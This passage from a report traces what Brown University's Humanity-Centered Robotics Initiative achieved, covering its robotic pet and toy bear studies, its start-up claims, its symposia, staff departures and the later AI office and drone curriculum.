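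Former Hasbro executives had formed Ageless Innovation, which took over the Joy for All line, with Ted Fischer as chief executive. Easterling interviewed Fischer for *Seniors & caregivers embrace robotic pets for companionship* during the pandemic, when the grant was more than two years old. He said the partners had done much of the research but had "just now started the prototyping process". He worried that new features would spoil the simple relationship between owner and pet, and doubted that a cat should give pill reminders, because a real cat would not. He was more interested in a chip that recorded how often and how long someone played with the pet, so that relatives could notice a change in routine. He ruled out a microphone or camera and promised to keep selling a version with no connection.

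The cat's purpose had changed considerably, from helping its owner directly by finding glasses to mainly informing the owner's family by recording play. Both may be worth having, but recording raises a question of consent that is especially awkward when the owner has dementia and believes the cat is real. Fischer would have let caregivers decide whether to use a connected pet. Some families wanted the original idea. Jeanne Elliott, whose 93-year-old mother had mild dementia and a Joy for All cat called Buddy, told Smith that a cat that reminded her mother to take her medicine would be "awesome".

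McKnight's later reported pilot studies and focus groups with residents and caregivers at retirement communities, and plans for a "smart collar" to hold the new functions. The researchers hoped to have a product ready for market the following year, but Fischer would not comment on future products. Older adults therefore helped shape the design, but no published trial appears to show that they lived with a working ARIES robot, or that one helped them find their keys or take their medicine.

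NSF lists three papers under the award. Two are Rebola and Ramirez-Loaiza's paper and the 2019 paper on norm competence by Malle and two colleagues. The third tested how people gain and lose trust in robots. It divided 798 participants among 32 conditions, which combined four scenarios, four qualities (reliable, capable, ethical and sincere) and a change for better or worse. Two broad kinds of trust, one covering reliability and capability and the other ethics and sincerity, fitted people's judgements better than four separate kinds. Designers could use this finding, since a robot pet that always finds its owner's glasses might still lose the owner's trust by seeming insincere. None of the three papers reports the assessment with cognitively impaired people that was planned as the grant's last stage.

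### A toy bear, and a company that scans crops

HCRI completed a smaller study with Sproutel, the maker of Jerry the Bear, a toy that teaches children with type 1 diabetes about their treatment through play. HCRI (2018) announced that it would compare the existing bear with a new prototype, and compare both with how the children had managed their diabetes before they received a bear. An innovation voucher from the Rhode Island Commerce Corporation paid for the work.

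In *Evaluating Psychosocial Support Provided by an Augmented Reality Device for Children*, Ullman, Phillips and colleagues report tests of the new prototype, which added audio feedback. Eleven participants took part in a laboratory version of the study and 14 in a remote version, each for about two weeks. The bear almost always had a positive effect on children and parents and never had a markedly negative one, but the researchers found no consistent preference for the new version. With so few families, they could easily have missed a modest advantage. The remote study gave much the same results as the laboratory one with less effort, which is useful for studying rare groups of patients. The researchers measured psychosocial support, not whether the bear improves control of the disease itself.

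This is the clearest case of HCRI doing what it had promised. A local company had a product with a social purpose, and HCRI's staff and students had the skills to evaluate it. Together they published their findings, including the unwelcome ones about the prototype. Haas was a co-author.

HCRI's claim to Cloud Agronomics is weaker. Its home page says that the company "started in the HCRI makerspace". Three undergraduates, Alex Zhuk, Jack Roswell and David Schurman, founded it in 2018 to find crop diseases from the air using hyperspectral imaging, which measures light in many narrow bands and can reveal changes inside a leaf before a farmer sees anything wrong. The founders' account in Brown University's *Brown student startup seeks to revolutionize crop disease prevention* (2020) begins with a solar-powered drone that took eight months to build and crashed in about eight seconds. Zhuk and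 Roswell then used money from the Brown Venture Prize to buy an instrument for measuring light, and drove around Florida's citrus farms taking readings from leaves by hand. They thanked the Nelson Center for Entrepreneurship, which awards the prize, and its alumni network, but the article does not mention HCRI.

Both accounts could be true, since the students may well have built their drone or early equipment in HCRI's workshop. Jim Kellner, an ecologist whom HCRI listed as a researcher, also advised them and in 2020 was about to become the company's chief scientist. But the founders approached him for his knowledge of remote sensing, and there is no sign that HCRI introduced them to him.

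The home page is also unreliable on the company's finances. HCRI described the company's latest funding as a $7 million Series A round, the stage that usually follows seed funding. Tepper (2020), in *Cloud Agronomics Raises $6M to Fight Climate Change Through Farming*, reported $6 million of seed funding. The company later changed its name to Perennial and raised an $18 million Series A, which brought its total to $35 million, according to the Nelson Center for Entrepreneurship's *Perennial*. Free parts and a workbench help students without money, but they explain little of that $35 million.

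### The XPRIZE and the Partnership on AI

HCRI also entered its work on norms in the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a $5 million competition for using artificial intelligence to address large social problems. XPRIZE's *Brown HCRI* describes the entry as an attempt to teach robots a community's norms and to evaluate the robots that followed them. At one stage, 59 teams advanced, and the judges chose HCRI as one of ten for special mention.

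HCRI announced this as a place in the "top ten", which was an early distinction rather than a final ranking. According to XPRIZE's *AI to solve global issues*, ten semifinalists presented their work in New York in February 2020, and the judges chose Aifred Health, Marinus Analytics and Zzapp Malaria as finalists. Zzapp won the $3 million grand prize in June 2021. HCRI was not a finalist, and XPRIZE does not name the other seven semifinalists, so it is unclear when HCRI left the competition. The judges looked for evidence of real-world impact and the capacity to expand it, which put HCRI at a disadvantage because its norms project had not reached that stage.

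The Partnership on AI (2018), which brings companies, universities and campaigning groups together to study good practice in artificial intelligence, named HCRI among its new members on 1 August 2018. HCRI announced its membership two days later. New members were to join working groups, but neither organisation has described what HCRI contributed to one. The Partnership on AI still listed HCRI as an academic partner in 2026, but the entry dates from July 2021 and is poor evidence that anyone at Brown still takes part.

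### What HCRI can take credit for

No publicly documented project followed HCRI's sequence from beginning to end. Walkerbot had a class, a team from several departments and a seed award, but the award came from OVPR rather than HCRI. ARIES won a large grant and a corporate partner, but no seed award for it is documented. HCRI has not announced a licence from either project.

Malle and Littman might have won the NSF grant without HCRI's help, since they had obtained DARPA money for the norms project before HCRI had any staff. The toy bear project with a small company needed more staff time. Someone had to find the company, agree on a study with it, recruit families and keep the three-year project going, and professors seldom have time for that. Haas had the time because the university's 2016 support had created a full-time post. On this evidence, funding that post did more to produce projects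 than the seed grants did, which made HCRI's partnerships unusually dependent on Haas staying.

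## What changed after 2019

HCRI planned to hold its third Societal Implications of Robotics Symposium (SIRoS) in 2019, but postponed it twice and finally scheduled it for February 2021. In January 2020, Brown CS (2020) gave the date as 20 March and the title as "Robots Entering Society". HCRI does not seem to have explained this first delay. Ten days before the event, Alden (2020) told the university in *Postponed* that it would move to "a future date". She gave no reason, but American universities were cancelling gatherings that week because of the coronavirus.

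According to HCRI's *Societal Implications of Robotics*, the rescheduled event was free and took place online on the afternoon of 24 February 2021, with eight talks and randomly matched three-minute video chats in place of a reception. HCRI repeated its warnings from 2017 about unequal access, lost jobs and deceptive attachments to robots. Two of the six featured speakers came from the robotics industry: Tom Calef, technology chief of the surgical company Activ Surgical, and Tom Ryden, who ran MassRobotics, a non-profit that supports robotics start-ups. The others were Kade Crockford, who works on surveillance at the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, the moral psychologist Sydney Levine, and two roboticists, Brian Scassellati of Yale and George Konidaris of Brown. "Robotics and Jobs" was one of the four topics, but none of the six speakers was an economist.

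The symposium probably went ahead, since speakers, a sponsor and registration were in place, but the advance notice is the only evidence for it. HCRI promised to put every talk online, but no recording or report of it seems to be public, and HCRI's page on the series ends with the 2017 event.

### The associate director leaves

The notice still named Peter Haas as associate director. Haas writes in *Peter Haas*, his profile on a website for freelancers, that he held the post from April 2016 to May 2021, so he left within about three months of the symposium. He also writes that he managed four staff, two postdoctoral researchers, and a workshop that served 400 students.

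This is Haas's own account, and some dates in his profile are wrong (his Yale degree begins in 2030), but other evidence fits. Brown announced funding for the post in January 2016, and HCRI's staff page lists two postdoctoral researchers. Besides Haas and the directors, that page names only Gonsher and Alden as staff, so the four he counts may include students or people who came later. Haas also lists himself as a semifinalist in the "X-prize AI competition". If he means HCRI's entry in the IBM Watson contest, HCRI was one of the ten teams left in February 2020, a later stage than its own announcement reports.

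Haas joined the market research firm IDC the month he left Brown. He returned part-time in 2022 to teach low-cost design and a summer drone course, and later ran the robotics department of a Massachusetts state development agency. HCRI's website lists no successor, but it still lists Haas, so it doesn't show whether Brown filled the post. Funding for the job may have ended when he left. ARIES, the robotic pet project, had more than two years left under Malle at that point.

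### From a robotics group to a campus-wide AI office

Littman went to NSF in 2022 to direct its Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, which funds research in fields including AI, robotics and human-computer interaction. Brown CS announced that the post would last two years and that he would keep his role at Brown, and described him as "currently co-directing" HCRI. He stayed three years and oversaw $200 million a year. With Haas gone and Littman at NSF, Malle was the only one of HCRI's three leaders whose main job was still at Brown.

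NSF told researchers in a 2025 newsletter that Littman had finished his service and returned to Brown. On 1 July that year he became the university's first associate provost for artificial intelligence. Provost Francis Doyle described the job in Brown University's *Michael Littman Appointed as Brown’s Inaugural Associate Provost for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Littman coordinates AI research across campus and leads efforts to find outside money for it. He also works to expand teaching about AI in all disciplines, advises administrative offices on using it, and builds partnerships with companies and public bodies. He reports directly to the provost. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown names Michael Littman inaugural Associate Provost for AI* describes a three-year appointment, which should run until mid-2028.

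This job is very different from leading HCRI, where membership was voluntary. The AI office is part of the university's administration and deals with everyone at Brown, and robots are not in its remit. In Brown University's *Q&A with Michael Littman* (2025), he compared Brown to "a little city" of chefs, police officers and accountants, and said AI might take over some of their paperwork. He said he knew of no other university that had put research, teaching and operations under one person.

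The university addressed teaching first. In early 2025, Doyle had appointed a committee on generative AI, co-chaired by Littman, who had studied at HCRI how a robot might learn a community's norms. The committee reported in July 2026. According to Brown University's *Q&A* (2026), it found that most students used generative AI in their studies, that many of those students worried about its effect on their long-term cognition, and that many course syllabuses lacked clear rules. It recommended publishing guidelines at once, then revising the academic codes and eventually agreeing standards with other universities. In August, an enlarged committee issued sample statements that faculty could put in their syllabuses for the new academic year.

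Littman has also had to approach job losses differently. In the 2025 interview he said that companies were already hiring more slowly for entry-level posts because chatbots suit the work that firms expect from new staff. Brown would therefore need to help its graduates "leapfrog over these entry-level positions". HCRI had hoped to design robots in a way that avoided replacing workers. Brown does not control how these chatbots are designed, so Littman turned to education instead, much as Jenkins and Peseri had in 2014.

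### Whether HCRI still exists

HCRI's website is out of date. In early 2026, it still listed Haas as associate director, nearly five years after he left, along with the two postdoctoral researchers who had joined ARIES in 2017. The newest blog post announces the Partnership on AI membership of August 2018. The home page text probably dates from late 2020 or soon after, because it says that Cloud Agronomics "just raised" money, and Tepper reported the company's funding in September 2020. That text was still there in July 2026, although the company had changed its name.

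HCRI stopped posting on its blog almost three years before Haas left, while it was working on ARIES and preparing a symposium. The lack of posts since then therefore does not prove that its work has ended.

Other evidence is mixed. The *Herald* called Littman HCRI's co-director in December 2024, in an article for which he answered questions by email. In May 2026, Brown University Library's *Sciences Library* still listed HCRI among the building's occupants, and the library's undated *Sciences Library Building Directory* puts it on the eighth floor. Listings like these can easily stay up after the groups they name are gone. However, Doyle's announcement praised Littman's leadership of "interdisciplinary initiatives" without naming HCRI. When Littman described Brown's AI research in August 2025, he singled out the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign and did not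 mention HCRI. HCRI is also absent from his current biography, Brown Technology Innovations' *Michael Littman*, and from the biography of Malle on the Davis Institute for AI's website in May 2026. Short biographies leave out a great deal, though, and I would expect either man to omit a minor role.

Brown does not appear to have published a notice closing HCRI, but a faculty group can lapse without a formal decision because its members do not depend on it. The symposium of February 2021 seems to be the latest dated event under HCRI's name, and the ARIES grant ended in August 2023. Members may still meet, or credit HCRI in their papers. HCRI most likely still has its name and rooms but no longer runs a programme of its own, though nobody at Brown seems to have said so publicly.

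### DuckieSky

The home page also promotes DuckieSky, a drone curriculum "under development by Dr. Tellex". That description is years out of date. Tellex and undergraduates designed a small, cheap four-rotor drone, and she began teaching introductory robotics with it in 2017. Brown University's *Brown professor brings drone-based robotics class to area high schools* (2020) reports that NSF and Amazon funding let her adapt the course for high schools. She worked with Duckietown, a project that already taught robotics using small wheeled robots.

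Each drone carries a camera and a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. Students assemble the drone and then program it to fly by itself. To hold it steady they use a PID controller, a standard method that repeatedly measures the error, such as the gap between the drone's actual height and the height it should have, and adjusts the motors by

correction = K_P × error + K_I × accumulated error + K_D × rate of change of error

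The first term pushes harder the further the drone is from its target. The second builds up when a small error persists, for example because the battery is weakening. The third damps the movement so the drone does not overshoot. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. In the Brown version of the course, students then make the drone locate itself with its camera, build a map and plan a route.

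In the summer of 2020 Tellex trained teachers from ten Rhode Island schools, and the grant was to provide parts for more than 200 drones. Tellex and Pimentel report in *EAGER* that the parts cost $225 a drone and that they distributed about 140 that autumn. They hypothesized that building and programming drones would raise students' interest in science and engineering, especially among under-represented groups.

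The curriculum continued beyond the grant's first schools. Duckietown's *Duckiedrone* (2023) describes a kit moving towards its third hardware version and plans for short online courses. In 2026 MassRobotics ran its eighth annual drone academy, where high school students spend a week soldering, wiring and programming their own drones. Amazon Robotics sponsors the academy. MassRobotics' *Summer Drone Academy 2026* (2026) credits Brown with the design and Duckietown with turning it into a product. Neither that page nor Brown's 2020 article mentions HCRI, so HCRI may have done little more than publicise the project.

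Tellex still teaches the course at Brown. In September 2026, Brown CS scheduled it to start in room 115 of the computing building and move after two weeks to the laboratory on the eighth floor of the Sciences Library. Both rooms were on HCRI's list of research spaces. Students work in groups and must attend in person, which Tellex presents as a response to AI. In *Go Find Your Robot* (Tellex and Watkins, 2026), she argues that students can find a better video of almost any lecture she gives, and that they are at Brown for the people.

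### Related research at Brown

HCRI's leading members have kept working on its subjects. Malle's 2026 biography includes moral competence in robots and socially assistive robotics among his research topics. Tellex, now an associate professor, runs her laboratory at Brown and also works with the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation. According to the institute's page *Stefanie Tellex*, she focuses there on foundation models for navigation and skill learning. Foundation models are large models that researchers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. 163 people from 22 countries wrote to ask about doing research in her lab in 2026.

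The largest new project resembling HCRI's is the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA), led by Brown computer scientist Ellie Pavlick. NSF is funding it with $20 million over five years, about twenty times the ARIES grant. Brown announced in July 2025 that ARIA planned to develop trustworthy, context-sensitive assistants, with mental and behavioural health as the motivating use (Brown University, 2025). Researchers from computer science, psychology and neuroscience came to Providence for its launch that November (Brown University, 2025).

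Like HCRI, ARIA combines the study of human minds with the building of machines and starts from a social need. These similarities do not make it HCRI's successor. ARIA studies AI assistants rather than robots, and it brings together several institutions under a single large grant.

### Robots in the home

When it opened its mock living room, HCRI (2016) imagined robots becoming "a ubiquitous part of everyday life" in the home, and it planned to study how people would live with them in the near future. Ten years later, Littman told Scallan (2026), in *From teaching machines to teaching people*, that work on a robot able to navigate someone's house was still "very far behind".

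Littman's reason comes from reinforcement learning, which works well in mathematics because an AI can attempt a proof, verify it and learn from the result. A robot in a house gains experience slowly and meets too many special cases. Littman said that researchers were trying to get around this by having warehouses full of robots practise at once, but he did not think the approach would scale. Tellex's Million Object Challenge, which rested on a similar idea, had fallen far short of its goal. Littman acknowledged that some colleagues think more data is the answer and that there is some evidence for their view. Tellex is trying to solve the same problem through her work on foundation models for navigation.

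HCRI's best-documented products mostly avoided the difficulty of navigating a house. The robotic cat and the toy bear did not need to navigate, and the person using the student team's walker chose the route.
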